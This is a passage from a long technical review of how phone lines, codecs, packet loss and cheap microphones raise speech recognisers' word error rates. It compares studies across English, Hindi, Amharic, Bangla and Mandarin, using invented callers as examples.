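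When a packet is lost, the receiver often repeats the last one that arrived. If several in a row are lost, it makes each repeat quieter until the sound fades out or a new packet arrives. This hides a short gap well in the middle of a vowel. But if the lost packets held the second "f" of "fifty", the receiver stretches the vowel before it, and the "f" is gone. The recogniser normally gets the audio with no mark showing which parts the receiver filled in.

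Packets tend to disappear in bursts. To imitate this, the researchers behind *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* used a model that switches between a good state, in which every packet arrives, and a bad state, in which half are lost. For an overall loss of 3%, the chance of switching from good to bad at each packet was 1.2%, and the chance of switching back was 18.8%. The average lengths of the two states follow from these:

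good state: 1 / 0.012 ≈ 83 packets, or about 1.7 seconds

bad state: 1 / 0.188 ≈ 5 packets, or about a tenth of a second

A three-second sentence would therefore contain one or two bad patches, each long enough to damage a consonant. A patch during a pause removes none of Grace's words, but one during "fifty" may keep the bank from getting the amount. So two calls with the same loss rate can produce quite different transcripts.

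The researchers treated 3% packet loss as the worst case on a well-managed mobile network and 20% as the worst case for calls over ordinary Wi-Fi. Listeners with hearing loss repeated 77.6% of words correctly over narrowband with no packet loss, and 73.6% with 3%. Over wideband, their score fell from 81.2% with no packet loss to 51.2% with 20%. Twelve listeners with normal hearing did about equally well on narrowband and wideband with no packet loss, but significantly worse on narrowband at 3%. This fits the idea that listeners can do without the upper frequencies in a clean call, but that these frequencies help them identify the remaining speech when packets are lost.

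### Why a wideband call can arrive in narrowband

Suppose Daniel phones the bank's ordinary number from his new smartphone. His phone and his 4G network both support AMR-WB, so the first part of the call carries frequencies up to 7,000 Hz. The bank's number belongs to another company's network, and the two networks must exchange the call in a codec both accept, often G.711. Equipment at the boundary decodes Daniel's speech, removes everything above about 3,400 Hz, halves the number of samples and re-encodes the result. From then on, his call has the same band limit as Grace's.

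Even if both networks support wideband, the line into the call centre may not. Call-centre equipment often accepts only G.711, as do many of the services that connect phone calls to software. A bank limited to G.711 receives no wideband speech by phone, even if its recogniser can process it. Daniel's speech may therefore be much clearer when he calls a friend on his own network than when he calls the bank.

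As of 2021, wideband calls between competing American mobile carriers, or between a mobile carrier and a fixed internet phone service, still did not work reliably. *Factors Affecting the Accessibility of Voice Telephony for People with Hearing Loss* notes that the issue had stalled since campaigners petitioned the US regulator about it in 2014. This may have improved since 2021, and it differs between countries.

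Saving data is no longer a good reason to limit calls to a narrow range of frequencies. AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s uses a fifth of the data of G.711 and carries about twice the range of frequencies. Altwlkany and colleagues used software to compare recordings before and after compression and estimate their sound quality on a five-point scale. English speech scored 3.03 after μ-law G.711 at 64 kbit/s, and 3.32 after Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at only 12 kbit/s. Opus probably gained from keeping frequencies that G.711 discards. The scores are a weak guide to a recogniser's errors because they estimate how speech sounds to people and varied with the speaker's sex.

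### Converting the call to 16,000 samples

Grace's word now reaches the bank as 8,000 samples a second. The recogniser requires 16,000, so the bank's software fills in the other 8,000 with values that continue the existing wave smoothly.

The new samples cannot contain the missing part of the "f". The filter removed everything above 4,000 Hz before the call was sampled, so many different sounds in that range, or none at all, could have left the same 8,000 numbers. A calculation using only those numbers cannot determine which sounds were there. Ordinary conversion leaves the range above 4,000 Hz empty and does not harm the lower frequencies, so the recogniser gets everything the line delivered.

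An experiment with German conversation supports the same conclusion. In *Automatic Recognition of Wideband Telephone Speech with Limited Amount of Matched Training*, Bauer, Abel and colleagues wanted to recognise wideband calls but assumed that 42 of their 56 hours of training speech were narrowband. Converting those 42 hours to 16,000 samples a second gave a WER of 39.95%, the same as reducing all the audio to 8,000 samples a second. Restoring the converted recordings' true upper frequencies lowered WER to 38.05%.

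Software can also estimate the missing frequencies from the lower ones. This works to some extent because the two are related. For example, a certain kind of weak hiss below 3,400 Hz often comes from an "s" with a strong peak above that frequency. In the tests by Bauer and colleagues, the best version recovered somewhat more than half the benefit of the true upper band, but it used phonetic labels, which developers can derive from the transcripts of training recordings and do not have for a new call. Without the labels, the best version recovered slightly under half. A wrong estimate during a live call may give an "f" the convincing upper frequencies of an "s".

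### The empty bands

The 80 frequency bands that a recogniser such as Whisper works from follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wider ones at high frequencies. A common formula for converting a frequency f in hertz to mels is

m = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

The upper limit of 16,000-sample audio is 8,000 Hz, or about 2,840 mels. Eighty overlapping bands need 81 equal steps to cover that range, so their centres are about 35.1 mels apart. The limit of a phone call's 8,000 samples is 4,000 Hz, which is about 2,146 mels:

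2,146 / 35.1 ≈ 61.2

The first 61 bands have centres below 4,000 Hz, and the other 19 have centres above it. Another common version of the mel scale, evenly spaced up to 1,000 Hz and logarithmic beyond, puts 18 above 4,000 Hz. Either way, slightly under a quarter of the recogniser's bands arrive almost empty. Spacing the bands evenly in hertz would leave half of them empty.

The real phone band is narrower than its sampling rate allows. Depending on the formula, 22 to 24 of the 80 bands are centred above the phone band's upper limit of 3,400 Hz. Another 8 to 11 are centred below 300 Hz, where the line weakens the sound without always removing it. In total, 30 to 35 bands are centred outside the nominal phone band. A codec or line that passes a slightly wider range would reduce that number. The simulated mobile calls of Bauer and colleagues, for instance, kept roughly 200 to 3,600 Hz.

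Empty bands involve both damage and mismatch. A recogniser trained only on wideband speech has learned to associate "s" with strong energy in the top bands. On a phone call, an "s" has only weak hiss in the middle bands and almost nothing above, a pattern that was more typical of an "f" or a pause in the training recordings. Training on phone calls can correct that association, but it cannot restore the peak that distinguished Grace's "s" from her "f". To tell those two sounds apart, even a well-trained recogniser has to rely more on loudness, neighbouring vowels and the rest of the sentence.

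## How much accuracy a telephone line costs

The argument's second premise is that recognisers are less accurate on phone audio. Nearly every study has found this, but estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points of WER. Much of that variation comes from other things that each study changed along with the line. The most useful experiments pass copies of the same recordings through different channels.

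### The same speech through different channels

NTIMIT is an early collection of telephone speech, made by playing recordings from TIMIT, a set of American English sentences read aloud in quiet conditions, into a telephone handset and sending them over ordinary phone lines. In one early comparison, accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower on NTIMIT than on TIMIT. Bauer and colleagues cite two evaluations in which mistakes in identifying individual speech sounds rose by 24% and 33% in relative terms. The recordings passed through both a handset and a phone line, so these figures don't measure the effect of the line alone.

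They do not isolate bandwidth either. In earlier tests with TIMIT speech, Bauer and colleagues found that such mistakes rose by 23% over a narrowband mobile network and by 19% over a wideband one. If the narrow band were the main problem, most of the rise should have disappeared on the wideband network, but only about a sixth of it did. The rest presumably came from things both networks do, such as compressing the speech.

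*Predicting Automatic Speech Recognition Performance over Communication Channels from Instrumental Speech Quality* (Fernández Gallardo, Möller and Beerends, 2017) separated the effects of bandwidth and compression more cleanly. The researchers used recordings of 37 Australians saying the same 322 words on three different days, and made a copy for each of 19 channel conditions. For each condition, they trained a new recogniser on two days' recordings and tested it on the third day's. Because each recogniser was trained and tested on the same kind of audio, the differences in accuracy mostly reflect the channel's damage to the speech, with little effect from mismatch between training and test audio.

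| Channel | WER |
|---|---|
| 16,000 samples a second, no codec | 15.3% |
| AMR-WB at 12.65 kbit/s | 17.9% |
| 8,000 samples a second, no codec | 19.6% |
| G.711 | 20.1% |
| GSM-EFR (a later GSM codec) at 12.2 kbit/s | 21.8% |
| AMR at 12.2 kbit/s | 22.8% |
| AMR at 4.75 kbit/s | 27.3% |

Halving the sampling rate, which removes the upper frequencies, added 4.3 points to the error rate. G.711 and the phone network's filter together added half a point, and the mobile codecs at their full rate added 2 to 3. At its lowest rate, AMR added 7.7 points, more than the loss of the upper frequencies did. Differences of about a point mean little here, because GSM-EFR and AMR at 12.2 kbit/s compress speech in essentially the same way and still scored a point apart.

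Wideband did not guarantee a good result. Speex, another codec, gave a WER of 36.3% in wideband at 3.95 kbit/s, far worse than G.711 in narrowband. Most mobile calls to a bank pass through two codecs in a row, but none of the tested channels did, so Grace's call could lose more accuracy than any single row shows.

The researchers also played nonsense words such as "afa" and "asa" to 30 listeners over the same channels. The listeners identified 96.8% correctly at 16,000 samples a second, 92.5% at 8,000 and 85.9% over AMR at its lowest rate. Across all the channels, the recogniser's WER rose by about one percentage point for each point that the listeners' accuracy fell, and a straight line through the results accounted for 95% of the variation in WER.

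Single words are a hard test because a recogniser cannot use the rest of a sentence to guess an unclear consonant. The researchers acknowledge that the recogniser was also weak, with only a few hours of training data. Bauer and colleagues measured a smaller loss on spontaneous German conversation. With 56 hours of matching training speech in each case, the word error rate was 36.83% over simulated wideband mobile calls and 39.58% over narrowband ones, a difference of 2.75 points.

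Cutting the wideband training speech by three-quarters, to 14 hours, raised WER on wideband calls by 6 points, to 42.83%. That is over twice the increase from using narrowband audio. A company with thousands of hours of old narrowband calls and a few hours of wideband ones might reasonably stay with narrowband.

How much accuracy a telephone line loses also depends on what speech the recogniser is set up to recognise. In *INSPIRE* (2004), Möller, Krebber and colleagues tested two commercial recognisers, one Greek and one German, that took spoken commands for lamps, blinds and televisions. Ten people recorded commands in each language, and the researchers played the recordings through simulated phone lines. An ordinary line with a 300–3,400 Hz band lowered word accuracy by about 1 point for the Greek recogniser and almost 14 points for the German one.

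The Greek recogniser used a grammar, a list of the ways words could follow one another in a command. The German one picked out keywords without a grammar. On clear speech, the Greek recogniser's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 74.9% when the researchers removed its grammar, so it relied heavily on context. The two recognisers and languages differed in other ways, but the result suggests that an automated line that asks "yes or no?" will lose much less accuracy than one that asks callers to describe their problem. With both the G.711 and G.729 codecs, accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of packets lost.

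### Bandwidth or compression?

Most of these experiments used recognisers that researchers had trained for the purpose. A company today is more likely to start from a large public model trained on huge amounts of mostly wideband speech. Such a model loses accuracy both because the telephone line degrades the signal and because telephone audio differs from the speech it was trained on.

Basu, K J and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, tested two such models on Hindi, a version of Whisper adapted to the language and a Hindi model from a different family, Conformer. They degraded clear recordings of people reading aloud and gave the models no extra training. To simulate 2G and 3G calls, they reduced the audio to 8,000 samples a second. They also passed the 2G audio through the original GSM codec. For 3G, they removed everything above 3,400 Hz but used no codec.

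GSM coding consistently raised the word error rate (WER). The 3G condition left accuracy close to that of the original recordings, even though it removed more than half of their frequency range. Opus, the codec common in internet calls, caused only a marginal loss. Basu and colleagues chart these results without listing the figures, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the loss.

Their experiment does not support their conclusion well. They call bandwidth the most critical of the audio factors and count 3G among the wideband connections that preserve accuracy, but their 3G condition was narrowband. It had the same sampling rate as the GSM condition, so the codec is the obvious explanation for the difference between them. Their 4G condition provides little evidence about wideband calls, because they filtered the audio at 8,000 Hz, which is already the upper limit for audio sampled at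 16,000 Hz. The advice to telephone companies to support wideband codecs may well be right, but this experiment does not show that it is.

In other tests, bandwidth accounts for more of the loss. *CIS-BWE*, a 2025 paper on software that restores missing frequencies, tested DeepSpeech, an older English recogniser, on clear read speech with no codec involved. WER rose from 2.1% at 16,000 samples a second to 6.14% at 8,000, an increase of about 4 points that almost triples the number of errors.

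The effect of a narrower band also varies greatly between models. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) compares aligners, programs that use a recording and its transcript to mark when each word starts and stops. On TIMIT, reducing the audio to 8,000 samples a second raised the average timing error of Alibaba's Qwen3 aligner from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds, but that of an aligner built on Meta's MMS speech model only from 29.2 to 29.8. Adding GSM coding made almost no further difference to the Qwen3 aligner and about a millisecond's difference to the other. These figures don't measure WER directly, but they show that losing the same frequencies can affect one model much more than another, which may be why the studies of bandwidth disagree.

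Basu and colleagues also tested whether software could undo the loss. They reduced the recordings to 8,000 or 4,000 samples a second, then converted them back to 16,000 in several ways. Ordinary conversion left a moderate loss. VoiceFixer and AudioSR, two neural networks that generate plausible upper frequencies, made the speech sound better to people but raised WER further. The researchers suspect the networks add sounds the speaker never made.

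The software in *CIS-BWE* had the opposite effect and cut DeepSpeech's WER at 8,000 samples a second from 6.14% to 3.9%. Imperfect guesses at the upper frequencies may help a recogniser that depends heavily on them but harm one that copes without them. The gain may be less reliable than it looks, though. In the same test, extending speech from 16,000 to 48,000 samples a second lowered WER from 2.1% to 1.5%. DeepSpeech works at 16,000 and cannot use the added frequencies, so something other than restored speech must have caused that improvement.

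In another of their Hindi tests, Basu and colleagues stored each sample with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 12 or 10 did little harm, but WER rose sharply at 8 bits and below. G.711 also uses 8 bits, but its amplitude levels are unevenly spaced, unlike those in the test. The half-point loss with G.711 in the Australian experiment is therefore better evidence about the codec.

### Simulated calls in Amharic

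The largest losses on matched recordings come from the benchmark of studio dialogues that Marilign and colleagues degraded with software. The recogniser with the lowest average WER across all conditions, Ethio-ASR-Amharic, scored as follows:

| Condition | What the software did | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean studio | Nothing | 40.57% |
| "Wideband phone" | Kept 200–3,500 Hz, evened out the loudness, added faint noise and mains hum | 49.29% |
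| "Narrowband 2G + packet loss" | Kept 400–2,500 Hz, flattened the loudness strongly, distorted the sound, added heavy noise and hum, cut one to three gaps of 50–200 milliseconds | 79.36% |

The benchmark's "wideband" row uses a phone channel that stops at 3,500 Hz, which is narrowband by any usual definition, whatever its sampling rate. That row is therefore the benchmark's nearest equivalent to an ordinary call, and the loss there is 8.7 points, including the effect of the noise and hum.

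The "2G" row adds up to a loss of 38.8 points, but it combines so many distortions that nobody can tell which of them caused it. Its band covers only about two-thirds of the normal phone band, and the recipe leaves out the GSM codec that every real 2G call uses. The result may resemble a very bad call from the edge of a network's coverage, but it doesn't represent 2G calls in general.

The paper's abstract reports a larger rise in WER, from 23% to 79%, or 243% in relative terms. The 23% comes from WAXAL, a different collection of Amharic recordings, so that comparison mixes the effect of the line with a change of speakers and material. On the same studio recordings, WER rose by 96%.

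The GSMA, which helped to produce the benchmark, has published another table of results, apparently from an earlier release. In it, the same recogniser scored 13.36% on clean speech, 19.22% on the "wideband phone" and 50.18% on "2G". It is unclear why clean speech was so much easier than in the later release. The rise under "2G" was 36.8 points, close to the later figure, but the relative rise was 276%, almost three times the later one. Quoting only the relative change could make a similar degradation look much worse in one release than in the other.

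Recognisers also differed widely. OmniASR-LLM-7B, a large multilingual model, was the best on clean studio speech, with a WER of 31.59%, and turning the volume down hardly affected it. On the "wideband phone", however, its WER rose to 84.33%, an increase of almost 53 points, compared with 9 for the Amharic model. A related but smaller model in the GSMA's table lost under 9 points in the equivalent condition, so the larger model's extra errors probably came more from a fault of its own than from the sound that the channel removed. Whatever the cause, a company that chose the best recogniser on clean speech would have given its callers a service that got most words wrong.

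Marilign and colleagues then tried to recover the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the Amharic model on 1,115 hours of speech, augmenting 10% of it with artificially degraded copies. WER in the "2G" condition fell from 79.4% to 60.7%. The extra speech helped more than the degraded copies when each was used alone. On WAXAL's read speech, WER rose slightly, from 23.2% to 25.8%.

A recogniser with a 60.7% WER still gets about three words in five wrong. The improvement may also be smaller on real calls, because the researchers used the same kinds of simulated distortion to create the training copies and the test conditions. The benchmark has only eight speakers, all from the Addis Ababa and Shewa varieties of Amharic, so it is much better for comparing channels than for predicting the WER of Ethiopian callers as a whole.

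### Sampling rate alone, in Bangla consultations

Good recordings of real conversations also allow controlled comparisons. In *Investigating Sibilant Fricative Representation in Bangla Telemedicine Speech*, Paul, Bouh and colleagues (2026) used 20 consultations between doctors and patients in Dhaka, recorded at 32,000 samples a second. They converted each recording to lower sampling rates, using 55 settings in all, and sent every version to Wit.ai, Meta's speech recognition service.

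The word error rate was 33.8% at 8,000 samples a second, 25.1% at 16,000 and 23.2% at 18,750. It hardly changed beyond that, reaching 23.1% at 32,000. The relevant comparison for telephone calls is between 8,000 and 16,000, a difference of 8.8 points. The researchers recommend 18,750 as the best single setting, but the rate was 23.9% at 18,500 and 24.2% at 19,000, so the advantage of 18,750 over these neighbouring settings is probably mostly chance.

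The result for 8,000 samples a second is hard to interpret. Raising the rate to 8,500 cut WER by 3.5 points, to 30.4%, but added only the sound between 4,000 and 4,250 Hz, which seems too little to explain the drop. The typical wait for a transcript also rose from 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, though the files were only 3% larger. Wit.ai may process audio at the standard telephone rate differently from audio at other rates. If so, part of the 8.8 points is due to the service rather than the missing frequencies.

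Recognition on a real call could be less accurate than Paul and colleagues found, because they used no phone line or codec, and their audio, sampled 8,000 times a second, kept the low frequencies that a phone network weakens. But a bank could choose a recogniser that handles audio at that sampling rate better than the one they tested.

### What happens on real calls

Real calls contain things the simulations leave out, such as traffic noise, interruptions, unfamiliar names and annoyed people, so a high WER on real calls is poor evidence about the line. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, describes a 2020 study by researchers at Avaya and three universities. Three commercial recognisers had WERs of 16.5% to 19.2% on 50 real customer-service calls, and 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard, which also consists of telephone conversations. Both sets of calls were narrowband, so the difference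 of about 7 points must come mainly from something else, perhaps the subject matter, the noise or the developers' long familiarity with Switchboard.

According to Kili Technology, two careful human transcribers of telephone conversation disagree on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. Some of the remaining errors reflect such disagreement rather than mistakes by the recogniser, so no recogniser can be expected to have an error rate much below that range.

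The real calls closest to Grace's situation are from rural India. In *Navigating the Reality Gap*, Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues (2025) tested IndicWav2Vec, a recogniser for Indian languages, on Hindi calls to health and farming helplines. WER was 41.72%, compared with 11.60% on Kathbath, a collection of clearly recorded read Hindi. The callers differed from the Kathbath speakers in dialect and speaking style as well as equipment, and many called from noisy places.

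Kathbath was also one of the two collections that Basu and colleagues filtered to the phone band, with little effect on WER. They used other recognisers, so the two results are not exactly comparable. Still, the loss of upper frequencies probably explains only a small part of a 30-point gap between Kathbath and the helpline calls. Most of the gap must then come from codecs, lost packets, noise and dialect, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

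When Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the whole recogniser on 103 hours of helpline calls, WER on the helpline fell by 10.8 points to 30.90%, while WER on Kathbath almost doubled to 22.88%. The helpline improvement reflects every kind of mismatch between the original training data and the calls, because the recogniser learned the callers' dialects and subjects together with the sound of their phone lines.

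### Agents and customers on the same call

Godambe and colleagues could compare agents with customers in their Indian customer-service calls. The call centre had recorded both ends of every call at 8,000 samples a second. The test calls included 285 agents and 657 customers speaking English, and 116 agents and 221 customers speaking Hindi.

| Recogniser | English: agents | English: customers | Hindi: agents | Hindi: customers |
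|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 27.5% | 30.3% | 47.2% | 53.2% |
| Google's telephony model | 25.0% | 29.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Nvidia's NeMo, before fine-tuning | 27.7% | 31.5% | 49.1% | 41.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 11.1% | 13.9% | 14.6% | 20.4% |

Training on the right kind of audio made a large difference. The best model was trained first on 100,000 hours of untranscribed support calls, then on 50 hours per language transcribed by people, and finally on several hundred more hours of customers' speech transcribed by other recognisers. Its overall WER on Hindi was 16.6%, about a third of Whisper's 49.2%. Google's model, which is designed for phone audio, did much better than Whisper in Hindi but only slightly better in English.

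These results cannot show how many errors the telephone caused, since no wideband recording of the same calls exists. But bandwidth alone cannot explain why the recogniser usually made more mistakes with customers than with agents, because it received both in narrowband.

In Hindi, the customers' WER was 6.0 points higher than the agents' with Whisper, 5.6 points higher with Google's model and still 5.8 points higher with the best fine-tuned model. Because the agents' WER had fallen so much, the customers' errors went from 13% more than the agents' to 40% more.

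Godambe and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to noise, because agents sit in offices and customers call from anywhere. This is plausible, and Basu and colleagues confirm that added noise raises WER in Hindi, but Godambe and colleagues did not measure the noise on these calls or how it related to the errors. The gap also varied widely between recognisers, although the noise in a recording is the same whichever one processes it. Before fine-tuning, NeMo did 7.3 points better with the Hindi-speaking customers than with the agents. After fine-tuning on the 50 hours of transcribed calls, it did 10.3 points worse with the customers. A model the researchers trained from scratch on the same 50 hours did 16.8 points worse with the customers.

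The training data explains these swings better. Agents supplied about two-thirds of the transcribed Hindi speech, and they repeat greetings and company policies that a recogniser can almost memorise. Customers mostly give short answers, and Basu and colleagues found higher WERs on very short utterances, which contain little context. When Godambe and colleagues added the extra hours of customers' speech to their best model's training data, the gap shrank from 8.0 to 5.8 points in Hindi and from 5.4 to 2.8 in English.

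The researchers added a recording to those extra hours only if two recognisers produced similar transcripts of it, and they discarded most of what they had collected. This is a sensible way to avoid training on bad transcripts, but it also tends to select clear speech on good lines. The callers with the worst connections, who most needed the extra data, probably contributed the least to it.

The line could still explain part of the accuracy gap between customers and agents. Both voices end up as 8,000 samples a second, but the customer's may first have crossed a radio link, passed through a mobile codec and lost packets, whereas an agent's microphone is usually connected directly to the call centre's equipment. A record of the codec and packet loss on each call would let researchers check this. They would also need to know more about the customers, who were calling about city transport and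 were not necessarily poor.

Error rates also vary widely on other collections of service calls, and the reason is unclear. Ampixa's *NepTel 0.2* contains real Nepali phone audio, and the four recognisers ranked on it had WERs of 33.5% to 47.6%. The best was Ampixa's own, and the collection is only 31.5 minutes long, so a few difficult callers could shift the scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had a WER of around 8% on *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), in which people with various English accents act out service calls. This result and Whisper's 53% on Hindi-speaking customers differ in language, recogniser and whether the calls were acted, and any of these differences could affect the error rate more than the phone line does.

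### The estimates side by side

Only comparisons that reuse the same speech can estimate how much accuracy is lost to a telephone line. In these comparisons, excluding the severe "2G" simulation and the collapse of OmniASR-LLM-7B, an ordinary narrowband channel reduces accuracy by between almost nothing and 9 points. The loss is larger when a mobile codec runs at its lowest rate. For a six-word request like Grace's to send fifty shillings to her sister, a 9-point loss would add roughly one error in every two requests, and a 3-point loss would add one in every five or six.

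| Study | Comparison | Rise in WER | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Gallardo and colleagues | Same English words at 16,000 and 8,000 samples a second | 4.3 points | Nothing; recogniser retrained each time |
| Fernández Gallardo and colleagues | Same words, uncompressed wideband and AMR at 12.2 kbit/s | 7.5 points | Codec as well as bandwidth |
| Bauer and colleagues | Same German conversations over AMR-WB and AMR | 2.8 points | Type of codec |
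| Basu and colleagues | Same read Hindi, original and cut at 3,400 Hz | Close to none | Nothing |
| Basu and colleagues | Same read Hindi, original and GSM | Consistent rise, shown only on charts | Codec as well as bandwidth |
| *CIS-BWE* | Same read English at 16,000 and 8,000 samples a second | 4.0 points | Nothing; older recogniser |
| Marilign and colleagues | Same Amharic dialogues, clean and "wideband phone" | 8.7 points | Noise, hum and evened-out loudness |
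| Marilign and colleagues | Same dialogues, clean and "2G" | 38.8 points | Extra-narrow band, distortion, heavy noise, hum and gaps |
| Paul and colleagues | Same Bangla consultations at 16,000 and 8,000 samples a second | 8.8 points | Possibly the service's handling of 8,000-sample audio |
| Kili Technology, on the Avaya study | Switchboard and real service calls | About 7 points | Speakers, subjects and noise; both narrowband |
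| Chauhan and colleagues | Read Hindi and rural helpline calls | 30.1 points | Speakers, dialect, speaking style, noise and handsets |
| Godambe and colleagues | Hindi-speaking agents and customers, best model | 5.8 points | Speakers, wording, noise and perhaps codec; both narrowband |

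## What cheap handsets and microphones add

In the invented phone swap with Daniel, Grace's feature phone added 3 points to her word error rate (WER). No real figure can replace this one, because nobody appears to have tested cheap and expensive phones with the same speech and compared a recogniser's errors by price. The nearest evidence comes from tests of separate microphones, a few smartphones and 1990s landline handsets. Equipment made a large difference in some of these tests, but price was a poor predictor of which equipment did worse.

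### How phones differ

Every microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, a pattern called its frequency response. It may weaken the hiss of an "s" or boost the rumble of traffic. The microphone's circuits also add a faint hiss, called self-noise, which can cover a quiet "f". If a voice is too loud for the circuits, they flatten the peaks of the wave. This distortion, called clipping, adds false frequencies that later processing cannot fully remove.

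The phone then processes the sound. Automatic gain control turns quiet speech up and loud speech down, but during a pause it may turn up the background instead. Noise suppression removes sound that resembles noise, which can include weak consonants. Many phones have a second microphone, away from the mouth, that helps the software estimate the background. Dust or a badly fitting case can block a microphone's opening and muffle the voice before this processing.

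The experiments link price to only two of these features, frequency response and self-noise, and only in a handful of separate microphones. *PhyAug* (2021) measured five, with list prices from $3.50 to $80. The two cheapest were noisier and responded more weakly between 5,000 and 8,000 Hz. Expensive phones probably have more microphones and better noise suppression on average, but that doesn't establish that recognisers make fewer errors with them. Wear depends more on a phone's age than on its original price, so it may affect people more if they buy second-hand phones or keep their phones for many years.

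A slow processor matters less on an ordinary call, because the recogniser runs on the bank's computers. An app that recognises speech on the phone itself may need a compressed model if the phone is cheap.

### Microphones from $3.50 to $80

To give several microphones identical speech, researchers usually play recordings through a loudspeaker. Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues (2020), in *Mic2Mic*, played 5.4 hours of LibriSpeech to three microphones at once in a chamber without echoes. DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that had not trained on any of the three, then transcribed the results:

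| Device | Price | Microphones | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in USB microphone | $5 | 1 | 26.1% |
| Matrix Voice | $55 | 7 | 41.1% |
| ReSpeaker | $80 | 7 | 23.5% |

The $5 microphone came within 3 points of the most expensive device and beat the $55 one by 15 points. The Matrix Voice recorded little energy at high frequencies, but Mathur and colleagues could not tell whether its hardware or its built-in processing was responsible.

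DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 6.5% on the original files, but the microphones may not account for the whole increase in errors on the re-recorded speech. The loudspeaker altered the speech before it reached any of them, so comparing the microphones with each other shows their effect better than comparing them with the original files.

Price was a better guide to accuracy in the *PhyAug* experiment, which used an iPhone 7 as the loudspeaker. The two cheapest microphones had the largest increases in WER. Across the microphones, WER rose by about 15% to 35%, presumably in percentage points, from 8.25% on the original files.

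Some of the cheap microphones' disadvantage might disappear on an ordinary call, because they were weakest above 5,000 Hz and the phone line discards everything above about 3,400 Hz. Another test by the same researchers is consistent with this. They filtered speech at 4,000 Hz and had a small network pick out ten command words, such as "stop" and "left". Its accuracy fell from 90% by 14 to 19 points, a much narrower range than in the transcription test, though this could also be because recognizing keywords is a simpler task.

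Much of the loss was due to a mismatch between the training speech and the microphones. In *PhyAug*, retraining the recogniser on speech altered to imitate each microphone's frequency response removed between 37% and 70% of the added errors. *MicAugment* (2020) reports recovering up to 70% of the lost accuracy in keyword recognition. Some of the remaining errors come from the microphone's self-noise, which imitating its frequency response does not address.

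Tests with live speakers avoid the loudspeaker problem. *MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded conversations on three devices at once, none of them a phone. Whisper's WER was 12.1% on smart glasses, 13.0% on a video-conferencing device and 18.7% on a ReSpeaker microphone attached to a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The conferencing device and the ReSpeaker were about equally far from the speakers, so the equipment probably explains most of the 5.7-point difference between them.

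However, that ranking came from conversations that people had divided into segments by hand. When one automatic program divided them instead, the ReSpeaker had the lowest WER of the three.

The effect of the device also varied between speakers. Switching from the conferencing device to the ReSpeaker raised WER from 21.2% to 39.1% for one English speaker, but lowered it from 24.2% to 23.0% for the Vietnamese speaker. The comparison covered only 65 minutes of conversation, so this difference may be due to chance. But if microphones affect some voices much more than others, a single figure for the handset gap would be misleading.

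### An iPhone, an Android phone and a studio microphone

The closest thing to a comparison of phones comes from AISHELL, a Chinese non-profit organisation. It recorded people reading Mandarin into an iPhone, an Android phone and a high-fidelity microphone at the same time. Du, Na and colleagues (2018), in *AISHELL-2*, trained a recogniser on 1,000 hours of the iPhone recordings and tested it on all three devices. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) and *ContextASR-Bench* (2025) give results for newer recognisers on the same test set. The figures below are error rates, which researchers usually count by character in Mandarin:

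| Recogniser | iPhone | Android phone | High-fidelity microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' own | 8.81% | 9.59% | 10.87% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Dolphin-Small | 4.42% | 4.74% | 4.78% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2.59% | 2.76% | 2.63% |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.84% | 2.63% | 2.76% |

Du and colleagues' recogniser did worst on audio from the best microphone. They attribute the iPhone's advantage to a mismatch between the other devices and the training audio, which came only from iPhones. The device made much less difference to newer recognisers. *ContextASR-Bench* covers seven, and for each the best and worst devices differed by less than 0.4 points. The iPhone came first with six of the seven, perhaps because their developers had trained them on AISHELL's public iPhone recordings.

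*AISHELL-1* (2017), which used an earlier set of parallel recordings, reports lower error rates for the Android phone than for the iPhone with all three recognisers. The best recogniser had error rates of 10.09% for Android and 10.90% for the iPhone.

These results suggest that a current recogniser can cope with different smartphones when people read clearly in a quiet room. They do not extend to basic phones or noisy places. They also provide little evidence about the effect of price, because Du and colleagues identify the second phone only as an Android smartphone. The test set has just ten speakers.

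### Carbon and electret telephones

In the 1990s, about half of existing telephones had carbon microphones, in which sound squeezes loose carbon grains and changes their electrical resistance. Most others used electret microphones, which have a permanently charged film and distort speech less. Rose and Potamianos, in *Time-varying feature space preprocessing procedure for telephone based speech recognition*, a patent from that period, tested a recogniser on strings of digits that people had spoken over the phone network. The table gives the errors per digit:

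| Training speech | Tested on carbon | Tested on electret |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Electret | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Both | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Carbon microphones did better in every row, even when the recogniser had trained only on electret speech. Potamianos, Lee and Rose (1995), in *A feature-space transformation for telephone based speech recognition*, call the result surprising. The patent's explanation is that carbon microphones suppress faint sounds, which vary widely and which recognisers of the time modelled poorly. Processing the calls to imitate this effect cut the electret error rate from 2.8% to 1.9%, which supports the explanation. But different people used the two kinds of handset, and the test included only 22 speakers, so the electret callers may also have been harder to recognise.

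Reynolds, in *HTIMIT and LLHDB*, cites this research for a 3.2-fold rise in digit errors when a recogniser trained on carbon speech handles electret speech. That figure compares 4.1% on electret calls with 1.3% on carbon calls, so it also includes whatever made the electret calls harder to recognise. Training on electret speech gave a 2.4% error rate on the same electret calls, so the mismatch raised errors only about 1.7-fold.

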